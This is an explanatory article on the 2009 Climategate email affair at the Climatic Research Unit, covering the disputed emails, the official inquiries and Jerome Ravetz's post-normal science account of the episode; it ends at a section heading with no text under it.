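# Climategate and the dispute over post-normal science

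## What was Climategate, and what is post-normal science?

Climategate refers to the unauthorized publication in November 2009 of emails and other files from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia in Norwich, England, and to the controversy that followed. Climate researchers had exchanged the emails privately over about thirteen years. Skeptics (people who dispute main findings of climate science or their use in policy, whom others call deniers or contrarians) took the emails as proof that the researchers had manipulated data, kept opponents out of journals and dodged requests for information. Official inquiries rejected the most serious of these accusations but criticized the CRU and the university for a lack of openness.

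Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, philosophers of science, developed the idea of post-normal science outside climate research in the early 1990s, for policy problems that ordinary research cannot settle on its own. After the emails appeared, Ravetz used the idea to explain what had gone wrong at the CRU, and his opponents replied that it had contributed to the problem.

### The unit, the panel and the graph

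Before the 1960s, mostly geologists and botanists studied past climates, and they worked on geological timescales. The university founded the CRU in 1972 as one of the first institutes to study more recent climates. It was small for its reputation. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010), the report of an inquiry the university commissioned after the affair, counted around 16 staff, with 3.5 established posts and the rest postgraduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

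The unit's best-known product is a record of land temperature. Staff collect thermometer readings from weather stations around the world, sort them into the squares of a grid, and calculate how far the temperature in each year since 1850 was above or below the average for 1961 to 1990. The unit began this work in 1978. NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and the US National Climatic Data Center also compile temperature records.

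Thermometer readings from the centuries before 1850 are too sparse to rely on, so researchers estimate temperatures from proxies, which are natural materials such as tree rings, ice cores and corals that can reflect the temperature at the time they formed. They compare a proxy with thermometer readings for the years in which both exist, estimate how the two are related, and use that relation to estimate temperatures in earlier years. The result is called a proxy reconstruction. Researchers have to assume that the relation was the same in, say, 1200 as in 1900, which nobody can check directly.

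The most famous reconstruction came from Michael Mann, an American climate scientist later at Pennsylvania State University, with Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes. Their 1998 paper reconstructed temperatures back to 1400, and a second paper in 1999 extended the Northern Hemisphere reconstruction back to 1000. The curve is nicknamed the "hockey stick" because it has a long, nearly level shaft and then turns sharply upward in the twentieth century. Earlier accounts had given more weight to a Medieval Warm Period, peaking between about 950 and 1100, and a Little Ice Age from about 1500 to 1850. Both were less pronounced on the new curve, and the warmth of the last fifty years looked unprecedented in a thousand years.

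The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave this research its political weight. The United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the panel in 1988 to assess published climate research for governments. Scientists volunteer to write and review its reports, which go through several drafts over years and end in a summary for policymakers. The panel's third report, in 2001, drew on the hockey stick.

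Mann was a lead author of that report. Phil Jones, the director of the CRU, was a coordinating lead author of the fourth report, in 2007. Keith Briffa, a CRU professor who worked on tree rings, was one of its lead authors. These three wrote 431 of the 1,073 emails in the first published batch, or about 40%. All three did research on past temperatures and helped write the assessments in which the IPCC advised governments how far to rely on such research, so a quarrel about their papers easily grew to include the IPCC.

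### From data requests to a closed police file

Direct challenges to the hockey stick reached peer-reviewed journals in 2003, one from the astrophysicists Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas and another from Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who had worked in the mining industry, and the economist Ross McKitrick. The German climate researcher Hans von Storch questioned the statistical methods in 2004. Mann, Jones, Briffa and others published rebuttals. In 2006 the US National Research Council and a team working for a congressional committee each reviewed the matter, and Russell and colleagues describe both reviews as critical of Mann's work. The IPCC still said in 2007 that Northern Hemisphere temperatures in the second half of the twentieth century were likely the highest in at least 1,300 years.

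By then much of the argument had moved to the web. RealClimate, a site that defends mainstream climate science, opened in 2004, and McIntyre's Climate Audit followed in 2005. The CRU researchers did not welcome this, because they wanted critics to go through private peer review and publication, as they did.

Critics answered that they could not reproduce the CRU's results without its data. They could press for it under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, in force since 2005, which gives anyone the right to request information held by a public body, including a university. Formal requests to the CRU began in 2007. Some sought thermometer data, some sought proxy data, and others asked who had changed the IPCC report and why. Replying was complicated because part of the thermometer data belonged to national weather services that had restricted its use. In five days of July 2009, the CRU received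 58 requests from McIntyre and people connected with his blog.

The files appeared on the web on 17 November 2009, according to *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry* (BBC News, 2012). Skeptic blogs spread them, newspapers took up the story within days, and the British columnist James Delingpole popularized the name Climategate. The emails came up often at the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, which opened on 7 December and where governments were due to make a new global agreement.

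The batch contained 1,073 emails, dated from March 1996 to 12 November 2009, as well as documents, spreadsheets and computer code. It made up less than 0.3 percent of the files on the CRU's backup server. Russell and colleagues presumed that somebody had picked the emails to support a particular viewpoint. They tried to find out more about the rest of the server but largely failed, partly because there was so much material and partly because the police were still investigating. Anyone who judges the researchers by these emails is working from a sample that an unknown person chose.

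A parliamentary committee and two inquiries for the university reported between March and July 2010. A second batch of emails went online shortly before the UN summit in Durban in late 2011. BBC News' *'ClimateGate'* puts the number of stolen emails and other documents at more than 6,000, and the intruder had taken more than the two batches contained. In July 2012 the Norfolk police closed their investigation without identifying a suspect. The Computer Misuse Act of 1990 set a limit of three years from the offence, and the police saw no realistic prospect of finding the culprit in the time left.

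### Hack or leak?

People have called what happened both a "leak" and a "hack", and the choice of word can carry an accusation. "Leak" tends to suggest an insider, perhaps a whistleblower troubled by the unit's work, while "hack" suggests a hostile outsider. Until 2012 the public had no official finding either way. The terms of reference for the Russell inquiry described the emails as "hacked", and some people who made submissions objected that nobody had established this. Russell and colleagues added a note that they had made no judgment on the question, though elsewhere in the same report they called the emails "leaked".

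The police concluded that the material had been taken in a hack. Their statement, reproduced in Climate Audit's *Norfolk Police Inquiry at East Anglia Ends* (2012), described a "sophisticated and carefully orchestrated attack" carried out remotely over the internet. BBC News reported from the police briefing that the CRU's servers were attacked several times between September and November 2009. The intruder broke a number of passwords, hid their tracks and laid false trails. Officers spoke to everyone at the CRU, looked for signs of entry around the unit, and found no evidence that anybody connected with the university had taken part. Julian Gregory, the detective in charge, would not rule out an insider because he had not found the person responsible, but he thought the sophistication of the attack made one less likely. He said that the selection of the material and its release just before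 UN conferences pointed to an attempt to influence them.

An outside attack is thus the best-supported account, though the public has to take much of it on trust. Climate Audit, itself a party to the dispute, complained that the police had not explained in detail why they ruled out a leak or an accidental exposure, and the complaint seems fair. The evidence for the motive is weaker still, since Gregory inferred it from timing and selection alone. The finding also did not settle what to call the event. The Independent's *Probe into leak of climate change emails is closed* reported the police verdict of an orchestrated attack but still called the affair a leak. It also mentioned that the government's former chief scientist had suspected a foreign intelligence agency, so "leak" does not always imply a whistleblower.

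### Normal and post-normal science

The "normal" in "post-normal" comes from Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their working lives on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they do not question. The framework determines which problems are worth attacking and what would count as a solution. Revolutions overturn it only occasionally. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, stressed that this routine allows researchers to ignore uncertainty and values. They handle uncertainty by habit, with standard techniques, and leave values unspoken.

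That is no great loss in a laboratory, but Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that it fails for policy issues of risk and the environment, where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". One of their examples was the rise in sea level that would follow from a warming climate. Every link from human emissions to the climate system to the sea is uncertain, yet rebuilding harbour cities and resettling people takes so long that waiting for all the facts would be imprudent. Authorities would also have to ask the public for sacrifices, and Funtowicz and Ravetz thought an appeal to scientific certainty that does not exist would surely fail. Here the scientific inputs are "soft" and the value commitments "hard", the reverse of the usual order.

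They set this out in a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis, systems uncertainty, measures how far a problem goes beyond what routine techniques can handle. The vertical axis, decision stakes, covers the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. Where both are low, applied science is enough, and Great Transition Initiative's *Democratizing Science* matches this corner to Kuhn's normal science. The next band is professional consultancy, the kind of judgment a doctor or safety engineer brings to a particular case. Post-normal science begins where either uncertainty or stakes are high.

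In ordinary research, specialists in the same subject referee one another's papers. Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted an extended peer community, in which non-specialists, including people the issue affects, also help to judge the quality of science used in policy. Investigative journalists, lawyers and pressure groups could all belong. Funtowicz and Ravetz argued that this would be fairer and would also improve knowledge, because people who live with a problem notice things that experts miss. Local citizens, for instance, first saw a pattern in the vague symptoms of what doctors now call Lyme disease. Such people may also bring what they called "extended facts", including anecdotes, informal surveys and "official information published by unofficial means". The CRU files later fit that last description, at least loosely.

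An obvious objection to including outsiders is that they lack theoretical knowledge and have interests of their own. Funtowicz and Ravetz replied that experts lack practical knowledge and have biases they do not notice. They saw a harder problem in campaigners who treat scientists as hired guns, expecting them to supply data that suit the cause and consent to the suppression of the rest. They asked whether such people could be legitimate members of an extended peer community but gave no rule for deciding. They said only that traditional science had always had members of this type and had relied on a shared commitment to integrity to maintain its quality.

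The later dispute depends on an ambiguity in the term. One passage of the 1993 article uses "post-normal science" to describe issues that meet the four conditions, while another uses it for "a valid form of enquiry" suited to such issues. Ravetz later named the two senses post-normal situation and post-normal practice. Calling climate policy a post-normal situation is a description, which may be true however climate scientists work. But to call for post-normal practice is to recommend that they change how they work, by bringing uncertainties and values into the open and accepting scrutiny from outside their field. The descriptive sense is still in use. *Post-Normal Science*, a University of Copenhagen glossary entry, presents the idea largely as a framework for understanding tensions between science and society.

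Somebody can accept the description of post-normal situations and reject the remedy. Scientists can also work in such a situation for their whole careers and practise only normal science. Funtowicz and Ravetz's remedy did not release anyone from ordinary standards, since they called post-normal science a complement to traditional science, not a replacement for it. A good part of the quarrel after 2009 was about whether scientists who took up the idea would keep to those standards.

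Ravetz held that the CRU researchers had failed because they worked as if their subject were still normal science, when it had long since become post-normal. His critics said the researchers were already too post-normal. They argued that post-normal thinking had led scientists to believe they could mix advocacy with research, and that the emails showed the result.

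## What did the disputed emails say, and what did the inquiries find?

Most of the emails in the first batch dealt with data analysis, conference plans and other routine business. The accusations rested on a comparatively small number. The most damaging were a 1999 email about a graph, a 2004 remark about keeping papers out of an IPCC report, messages from 2003 about the journal *Climate Research*, and a series of messages about refusing data requests and deleting correspondence.

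Two British inquiries dealt with most of these. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported first, in *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010). Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant, led the longer inquiry, which the university commissioned. His team judged the most famous email more strictly than the committee did.

### "Hide the decline"

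On 16 November 1999 Jones told colleagues that he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick of adding in the real temps to each series" from 1981 onwards, and from 1961 for Briffa's series, "to hide the decline". Mike is Mann, whose 1998 paper had appeared in *Nature*. The series were reconstructions of past temperature that Jones was preparing for the cover of the 1999 edition of the World Meteorological Organization's annual climate statement.

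Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, and the US senator Jim Inhofe took the words to mean that scientists had hidden a fall in global temperatures. That reading cannot be right, because thermometers showed no such fall and 1998 was the warmest year then on record.

The decline was in Briffa's tree-ring series, which used ring density. Researchers drill cores from trees and measure the width and density of the rings. Where cold limits growth, warm summers tend to leave wider or denser rings. Jones told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that Briffa's series matched thermometers very well from the late nineteenth century until 1960, after which the trees "did not go up as much as the real temperatures had". Specialists call this divergence. It affects only some tree-ring series, and nobody fully understands the cause. Briffa and his colleagues had described it in *Nature*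 in 1998, and had advised against using the post-1960 part of their series.

For the cover, Jones cut Briffa's series at 1960, removing the part that disagreed with thermometer readings, and added those readings from 1961 onward. He then smoothed the combined series by replacing each value with an average of itself and its neighbours, so that it appeared as a single line with no visible join.

The numbers in the following table are invented to show the effect. They are degrees above or below a long-run average. Each smoothed value is the mean of that decade and the decades just before and after it. The first and last decades have only one neighbor, so their smoothed values are means of two decades.

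| Decade | Tree rings | Thermometers | Joined series | Tree rings, smoothed | Joined series, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1940s | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1950s | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1960s | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 1970s | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1980s | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1990s | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.55 |

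The smoothed tree-ring series ends at −0.2, and the smoothed joined series ends at 0.55. The thermometer readings also raise the curve slightly before the join. If Jones had cut the invented series after the 1950s and added nothing, the smoothed line would have stopped at 0.15 instead of passing through 0.2.

The thermometer readings of recent temperatures were accurate, so the joined line shows the 1990s more accurately than the tree rings do. But a reader who takes the whole line for a reconstruction will think the tree rings tracked the recent warming closely, and will trust them more for the Middle Ages than the evidence warrants. If these trees failed to register warmth after 1960, they may also have failed to register it in 1100. Lord Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a skeptic think tank, made roughly this point to the committee.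 The earlier record could still be sound if something peculiar to the late twentieth century caused the divergence, but nobody can be sure of that without knowing the cause.

Jones said he had written the email in haste to people who had supplied the data, and that "trick" meant the best way of doing something. Lawson and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee both accepted that meaning. The committee read "hide the decline" as shorthand for "discarding data known to be erroneous", and thought the papers on divergence refuted the charge of a conspiracy to hide evidence.

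The committee was too easy on Jones here. Nobody had shown that the ring measurements were wrong, but their relation to temperature had broken down, which is a different problem and a more awkward one for anyone reconstructing past climates. A paper in *Nature* also doesn't inform a government official looking at the cover of a brochure.

Russell and colleagues did look at the cover. The caption explained that the curves came from tree rings, corals, ice cores and lake sediments "along with historical and long instrumental records", without saying where one kind of data ended and the other began. They found the figure misleading because it did not disclose that data series had been cut and spliced together, though they did not object to either practice in itself. They noted that the statement was a short annual document that did not have the standing of an IPCC report, and that its text hardly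 discussed the figure. But a similar figure had appeared in the IPCC's 2001 report, and the image had become iconic.

They also found that CRU scientists had discussed divergence openly in the research literature, and that the IPCC's 2007 report dealt with it at length. Some of the private emails also strongly suggest that the researchers were not conspiring to fake a result, because they show them raising doubts and disagreeing with each other. In September 1999, two months before Jones wrote about the decline, Briffa warned in an email that the early data were much less reliable than they appeared, and that it was hard to attach genuine confidence limits to them. In 2003 he wrote that he did not side with Mann on how warm the medieval period had been, though he still thought recent warmth was probably unprecedented.

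So the 1999 email is evidence of a fault in how Jones presented data to non-specialists, but not evidence that anyone invented a warming trend.

### Keeping two papers out of an IPCC report

On 8 July 2004 Jones sent Mann an email with the subject line "HIGHLY CONFIDENTIAL". He called one recent paper garbage and said he could not see either of two papers appearing in the next IPCC report. He promised that he and Kevin Trenberth would find a way to exclude both, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Trenberth, an American climate scientist, was coordinating the chapter on observed temperatures with Jones.

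The paper Jones called garbage, by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, questioned whether researchers had properly removed non-climatic influences from the thermometer record. Jones compiled one of the main versions of that record, so he was promising to exclude criticism of work in his own field from a report in which he would advise governments how good that work was.

Jones did not carry out the threat. The 2007 report cited and discussed both papers, although McKitrick complained that it dismissed his without adequate support. Jones told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that both papers were already in print and that he had only been saying he did not think they were very good. The committee found no attempt to subvert peer review and said that nobody should criticize academics for informal comments on papers.

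Russell and colleagues looked more closely at how the IPCC worked. They took evidence from the review editors, who check that chapter authors have dealt with reviewers' comments, and concluded that Jones was one of a large group jointly responsible for the text and could not have settled its final wording alone. They also rejected critics' charge that Briffa had broken IPCC rules by citing a then-unpublished paper that defended the hockey stick.

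These findings show that the IPCC's procedures could withstand one hostile author. They reveal little about Jones's intentions, and "informal comments" is a mild description of a plan to exclude papers. McKitrick told the committee that scientists who supply climate data to the IPCC should perhaps not serve as lead authors of chapters that judge the quality of those data, a suggestion that does not depend on anyone's motives.

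### The campaign against *Climate Research*

In January 2003 *Climate Research* published the paper by Soon and Baliunas that challenged the hockey stick. Tim Osborn of the CRU circulated it in an email that is among the most duplicated in the released files. Mann suggested that colleagues should stop regarding *Climate Research* as a legitimate peer-reviewed journal and might stop submitting papers to it or citing it. Jones said he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of the editor responsible.

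That editor was Chris de Freitas, a climate scientist in New Zealand. He wrote in June 2003 that his integrity had been "attacked in the process" and that the people leading the attack were hardly impartial. He said the CRU had a large stake in climate research funding, which paid most of its staff. Skeptics saw the episode as an organized boycott meant to punish a journal for publishing an unwelcome conclusion.

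Mann and his colleagues held that the paper was bad and should never have passed review. Hans von Storch, the journal's incoming editor-in-chief, agreed, and he resigned when the publisher would not let him print an editorial about the failure of its review process. Several other editors also left. Von Storch's resignation is the best evidence that the complaint against the journal had substance, because he was no ally of the CRU group and published his own criticism of the hockey stick's statistics the following year.

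Russell and colleagues examined this case and two other disputes about journals, and found no evidence that CRU scientists had subverted peer review in any of them. They had asked Richard Horton, editor of *The Lancet*, to explain how journals work in practice. They concluded that researchers in contested fields often take strongly opposed positions and express them forcefully, and that this does not generally threaten the integrity of peer review.

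I think they were right that scientists may shun a journal they consider incompetent. Yet the researchers' own position was uncomfortable.

In 1999 Jones had written that he would ignore skeptics "until they get to the peer-review arena". When two of them published in a peer-reviewed journal, he and Mann turned against the journal. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the researchers were defending standards or changing the requirements after skeptics had met them.

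Benny Peiser, who had been editing papers for the journal *Energy & Environment*, later accused Jones of trying to suppress an allegation of fraud. The allegation concerned a study Jones published in 1990 on how the growth of cities affects temperature readings. It used Chinese weather stations that, according to his collaborator Wei-Chyung Wang, had seen few if any changes of site or instruments. Douglas Keenan, a British critic, wrote an article claiming that Wang had made this up. When Peiser asked Jones for his view of the article, Jones advised rejecting it, but the journal published it anyway.

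Wang's university investigated and found no evidence of fabrication. Jones conceded to *Nature* in 2010 that the stations "probably did move" and that losing the records of their history was not acceptable. A new analysis he published in 2008 had found that the stations' exact locations made no important difference to the result for 1954 to 1983. Russell and colleagues accepted that paper as a proper answer, though it came 18 years after the original study.

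### Refused requests and deleted emails

The inquiries found most fault with how the CRU handled requests for data. Warwick Hughes, an Australian earth scientist, had asked Jones for the unit's station data. Jones answered that he had some 25 years invested in the work, and asked why he should hand over the data when "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". The remark did Jones lasting harm because looking for mistakes is one of the main reasons to check anyone's research.

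In February 2005 Jones told Mann that if two of their critics ever heard of the new Freedom of Information Act, he would "delete the file rather than send to anyone". The critics wanted something fairly modest, a full list of the stations in the CRU's temperature record. The CRU had published a list of the 3,276 stations in the 1986 version, but not of the roughly 1,000 it added later, so nobody could repeat the calculation exactly. The university logged a formal request in January 2007 and refused it on the grounds that the raw readings were publicly available, but those readings did not identify the stations the CRU had used. It released the full list of 4,138 stations that October, after an appeal and further prompting.

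Jones faced real obstacles. When the university asked national weather services for permission to publish the data they had restricted, seven countries refused and about half did not reply. The unit was also small, and by the university's count it received 61 requests in July 2009, compared with two in all of 2008.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee did not think the flood of requests explained the refusals. It largely agreed with Lawson that the refusals came first and provoked the flood. Richard Thomas, Information Commissioner until 2009, did not consider 61 requests a huge number.

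An email from December 2008 also suggests that the university's officials gave way to the researchers. Jones wrote that the staff member responsible for information requests had at first said the CRU must comply, but changed their mind after a couple of half-hour sessions in which he showed them what the Climate Audit blog was like. The Act entitles people to an answer regardless of the institution's opinion of them. The committee found evidence, on the face of it, that the university had supported a culture of withholding information from skeptics.

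The findings on tree rings were more mixed. Critics accused Briffa of withholding measurements from the Yamal peninsula in Siberia, where the number of sampled trees fell sharply in the most recent years. Russell and colleagues found that Russian researchers owned the data, that Briffa had correctly referred the one person who requested the data to them, and that this person received a copy in 2004. Still, the data did not reach a public archive until 2009. The team thought the CRU should have made sure that the data behind its publications were archived sooner, even when others owned them.

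The most serious messages date from May 2008. David Holland, a British critic of the IPCC, had asked for Briffa's and Osborn's correspondence about their chapter of the 2007 report, known as AR4. On 9 May Jones forwarded Holland's request to colleagues and said they thought they had found a way around it. On 29 May he wrote to Mann: "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" He said Briffa would do the same. He asked Mann to pass the same request to a colleague, Eugene Wahl, and said another, Caspar Ammann, would also get it. In December 2008 he mentioned deleting "loads of emails" about two months earlier. After the files came out, he told *The Guardian* that nobody at the CRU had deleted any emails or data.

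Section 77 of the Freedom of Information Act makes it a crime to destroy or conceal requested information to prevent its disclosure. But another law requires prosecutors to start such cases within six months of the offence, and these emails became public about 18 months after Jones wrote them. On 22 January 2010 Graham Smith, the Deputy Information Commissioner, said that the university had not handled Holland's requests as the Act required, and that it was far too late to consider a prosecution.

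The university protested that Smith's office had not investigated anything. The office conceded that it had issued no formal decision, but maintained that "the elements of a section 77 offence may have been found here". In March it confirmed that it was no longer considering a prosecution because of the time limit.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee rebuked the Commissioner's office for claiming more than it could substantiate. It also found prima facie evidence that the CRU had broken the Act, but said nobody could be certain without a proper investigation. Thomas told the committee that his former office could rarely discover such an offence within six months, and the committee asked the government to review the limit.

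Russell and colleagues reported evidence that researchers might have deleted emails to make them unavailable if someone later requested them. No court considered the matter, so "time-barred" leaves the question of guilt open, although people on each side have cited the episode as if it settled that question.

### The inquiries, and a test of the temperature record

The inquiries had different remits, and people who write that they all "cleared the scientists" tend to lose sight of this.

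| Inquiry | What it examined | How it worked | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons committee, March 2010 | Access to data, and whether the university's own reviews were adequate | One hearing and 58 written submissions | No systematic attempt to mislead; a culture of withholding information |
| Lord Oxburgh's panel, April 2010 | The integrity of the CRU's published research | Seven scientists read eleven publications and interviewed staff | No deliberate malpractice; too little collaboration with statisticians |
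| Russell and colleagues, July 2010 | The honesty, rigour and openness of CRU scientists | About 100 submissions, interviews, and a test of the temperature data | Honesty and rigour not in doubt; a consistent failure of openness |
| Pennsylvania State University, February and July 2010 | Whether Mann had committed research misconduct | A preliminary inquiry, then an investigation by a panel of professors | No misconduct |

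American agencies also examined the emails. Opponents of regulation, including the state of Texas, had petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The agency reviewed the emails and rejected the petitions in July 2010. The inspector general of the Department of Commerce examined messages involving the department's own climate scientists and reported in 2011 that the scientists had not manipulated data. The inspector general of the National Science Foundation, which had funded some of Mann's research, closed a separate case on him that year without finding misconduct.

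Of these bodies, Russell and colleagues checked the science most directly. Skeptics had alleged that the CRU blocked access to raw thermometer readings and adjusted them to produce a warming trend. The team tested this by trying to build a global temperature record without the unit's help. They downloaded station readings from two American archives, and obtained some directly from Japan's weather service to see whether that was possible. They gridded and averaged the readings much as the CRU does, and smoothed the result over five years. Writing the code took less than two days.

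The Muir Russell review team produced three temperature curves, two from unadjusted readings and one from adjusted readings, and all three agreed very well with the CRU's own. The CRU had adjusted the readings from about a tenth of its stations, which made no significant difference to the global trend. It could not have withheld the raw data, because anybody could get them elsewhere, and it could not have fabricated the trend unless several independent organizations had joined in.

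This is strong evidence against the charge of fabrication, but the team pointed out that they had not tested whether the readings represent global temperature correctly. They did not examine the drop in the number of stations after 1991 or influences such as the growth of cities. If the thermometers shared a bias, it would appear in all four curves. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee partly addressed this concern by citing two satellite records, which rely on entirely different measurements and also confirmed the CRU's findings.

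The exercise also damaged the CRU's case for secrecy, because if a review team could reproduce the trend in a few days from public sources, the unit had little to fear from publishing its list of stations. Russell's team could match only 90% of the stations on that list to one of the main archives, and judged that assembling the rest would take substantial work. They called the CRU's responses to reasonable requests "unhelpful and defensive" and criticized the university's senior managers for not taking responsibility for legal compliance.

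There was no comparable test of the tree-ring work. Russell and colleagues asked whether the IPCC's 2007 report had presented the reconstructions fairly, and found that it had shown every relevant published reconstruction they knew of and had made the uncertainty plain. Critics said the Yamal series had skewed the overall results. Russell's team replied that only four of the twelve reconstructions in the report used the series, though it was disputed whether a fifth did, and that nobody had shown in a peer-reviewed journal that replacing it would change the conclusions.

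News coverage mostly led with the findings of no misconduct. Vergano's *Probe clears scientists in 'Climategate'* reported in USA Today that the last inquiry had cleared the researchers of misconduct and had called for them to be more open with data. Scholars and Rogues (2010), a blog, wrote that the four earlier reviews had all found no misconduct by "the CRU scientists", although one of them, by Pennsylvania State University, had investigated only Mann, who did not work at CRU. UK Parliament's own announcement, *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010), led instead with the call for transparency.

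### Objections to the inquiries

The fullest attack on the inquiries came from Andrew Montford, a British skeptic who had already written a book on the hockey stick. The Global Warming Policy Foundation published his report, *Climategate Inquiries*. According to its foreword, the three British inquiries were hurried and had unclear terms of reference, and the organizers had taken too little care to choose balanced and independent panels. The Foundation was a party to the dispute, and its leaders had given evidence against the CRU, but some of the criticism holds up.

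Montford's critique is most convincing about the Oxburgh panel. On 1 March 2010 Edward Acton, the university's vice-chancellor, told Parliament that he would appoint a panel to "reassess the science and make sure there is nothing wrong". But the panel, which reported six weeks later, examined whether the researchers had worked honestly and expressly did not assess whether their conclusions were correct. Its report was a few pages long. Montford also objected that the Royal Society, which advised on the panel, had let the CRU suggest the papers for review.

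The university replied that it had drawn up the list in consultation with the Royal Society, from key publications it had already named in its evidence to Parliament, and that the panel could ask for anything else it wanted. The panel included a leading statistician, David Hand of Imperial College. Trevor Davies, the university's head of research, added that no group of eminent scientists would be acceptable to everyone who had taken a position on the affair. These are fair answers about the choice of members, but they do not address the complaint about scope.

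The other inquiries did not fill the gap either. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee ruled out a detailed assessment of the science and expected Oxburgh to deal with "hide the decline". Russell and colleagues did not judge whether the CRU's work was valid. They argued that only ordinary scientific debate could decide that, not a review of emails and interviews about people's conduct. This is a good argument, but it left no official inquiry that ruled on whether the CRU's tree-ring reconstructions were right.

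Critics of the Russell inquiry focused on its independence. The University of East Anglia had commissioned it and chosen its chairman. The university said that none of the team had links to the CRU or the IPCC, but one member, Geoffrey Boulton, had worked in its School of Environmental Sciences from 1968 to 1986, the last six years part-time. He said he had had no professional contact with the university since then. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned from the team on the day of its launch, after critics found an interview in which he appeared to side with the researchers. Russell replied that anyone with the right qualifications would have formed an opinion on climate change.

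The Russell inquiry's methods also drew complaints. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had urged Russell to hold interviews in public wherever possible. His team held them in private, published notes instead of transcripts, and interviewed hardly anyone from outside the university. The team said that its conclusions rested on facts anyone could check, and that fairness required it to hear the people it was judging, who did not include the critics. Critics did send written evidence.

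That defence works well for the temperature record, which the team checked for themselves, but badly for the deleted emails, where the main facts were what Jones had done and why. A newly elected Commons committee returned to the inquiries in January 2011 and learned that Russell had not asked Jones directly whether he had deleted emails. The vice-chancellor assured the committee that the emails still existed. Its members thought it unsatisfactory to have to rely on his word, but they also wanted the university and the scientists to make their reforms and move on.

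### What changed afterwards

In 2010, Graham Stringer, a Labour member of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, asked Jones why he did not publish the data and computer code behind all his papers. Jones said it was not standard practice in the field. When Stringer asked how science could then progress, Jones replied, "Maybe it should be standard practice". The committee judged that Jones's conduct had been in line with common practice in climate science, but that the practice had to change. It wanted climate scientists to publish their raw data, full methods and code online, and to state openly where a commercial or security restriction prevented this.

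Russell and colleagues recommended that the CRU publish enough information with each paper for others to replicate the results, and that it keep a snapshot of the data behind every important publication. They also wanted an international standard for identifying weather stations, since different archives used different names and numbers for the same station.

Some of the data were already becoming public. In December 2009 the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, released a program that calculated the global average temperature. Sweden dropped its objection to publication in March 2010. In June 2011 the Information Commissioner ordered the university to give an Oxford physicist station data that the CRU had earlier shared with another researcher. The next month the university published nearly all of its remaining station data, except for a few stations in Poland, which had refused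 permission. Jones had stepped aside as director in December 2009 and returned to the unit as director of research after the Russell inquiry reported.

In March 2010 the IPCC's chairman and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. They did so partly because of the emails and partly because critics had found errors in the IPCC's 2007 report, including a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. A committee under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, reported in August. It considered the assessment process successful overall but recommended an executive committee with some members from outside the climate field, a policy on conflicts of interest, more consistent language about uncertainty, and a stronger role for review editors. The IPCC adopted a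 conflict-of-interest policy and set up an executive committee in 2011.

One of the Shapiro committee's recommendations applied directly to the kind of exclusion Jones had threatened in 2004. The committee said lead authors should document that they had considered a range of scientific viewpoints, and review editors should make sure that properly documented alternative views had received due consideration.

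## How did Ravetz explain the affair?

The inquiries mostly asked whether particular scientists had behaved honestly. Ravetz asked why capable researchers had come to treat critics and data requests as they did, and he thought it was because of the kind of science they believed they were doing. He was 80 when the emails appeared, had trained as a mathematician, and had written about quality and ethics in science since the early 1970s.

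Ravetz developed his explanation in four main texts between December 2009 and 2012. His diagnosis of climate research changed little, except that it grew harsher in places. He revised his own theory more, because readers of a skeptic blog attacked it and he thought some of their criticisms were effective.

### The BBC article with Mike Hulme

The first text was an article for the BBC's website on 1 December 2009, two weeks after the files went online. Ravetz wrote it with Mike Hulme, a climate researcher at the University of East Anglia, where CRU was based. They argued that scientific knowledge that is to guide policy must be warranted by science's own norms, validated by a community wider than the specialists, and exposed in the new media.

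Scientists expected one another to meet the first condition, sharing data and answering critics, long before anyone wrote of post-normal science. The other two are easier to dispute, since a temperature reconstruction can be correct even if no outsider has looked at it. They make more sense as conditions for public trust, because a citizen who cannot judge tree-ring statistics can still notice whether researchers answer questions or avoid them.

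Hulme had already used the idea of post-normal science in *The Guardian* in 2007. Krauss, Schäfer and von Storch (2012) quote him in *Introduction* as writing that science turns post-normal when people argue as often about its process as about its facts. By process he meant who gets funded, who evaluates quality and "who has the ear of policy". The quarrels around the CRU closely match this description. De Freitas complained about the unit's funding, Mann and Jones fought over the standing of a journal, and skeptics objected to who wrote the IPCC's chapters.

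Hulme and Ravetz also proposed a citizens' panel and criticized the IPCC. Jeroen van der Sluijs, a Dutch researcher on environmental risk, later criticized the IPCC in detail along post-normal lines in a paper for *Nature and Culture* (volume 7, issue 2). He compared three ways experts can advise governments. In the first, they "speak truth to power" and treat uncertainty as a temporary gap in their knowledge. In the second, they treat disagreement as a nuisance and negotiate a consensus before advising the government, which is how he thought the IPCC worked. In the third, which he preferred, they accept that some ignorance will remain and openly examine what it means for policy.

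### The essay on Watts Up With That

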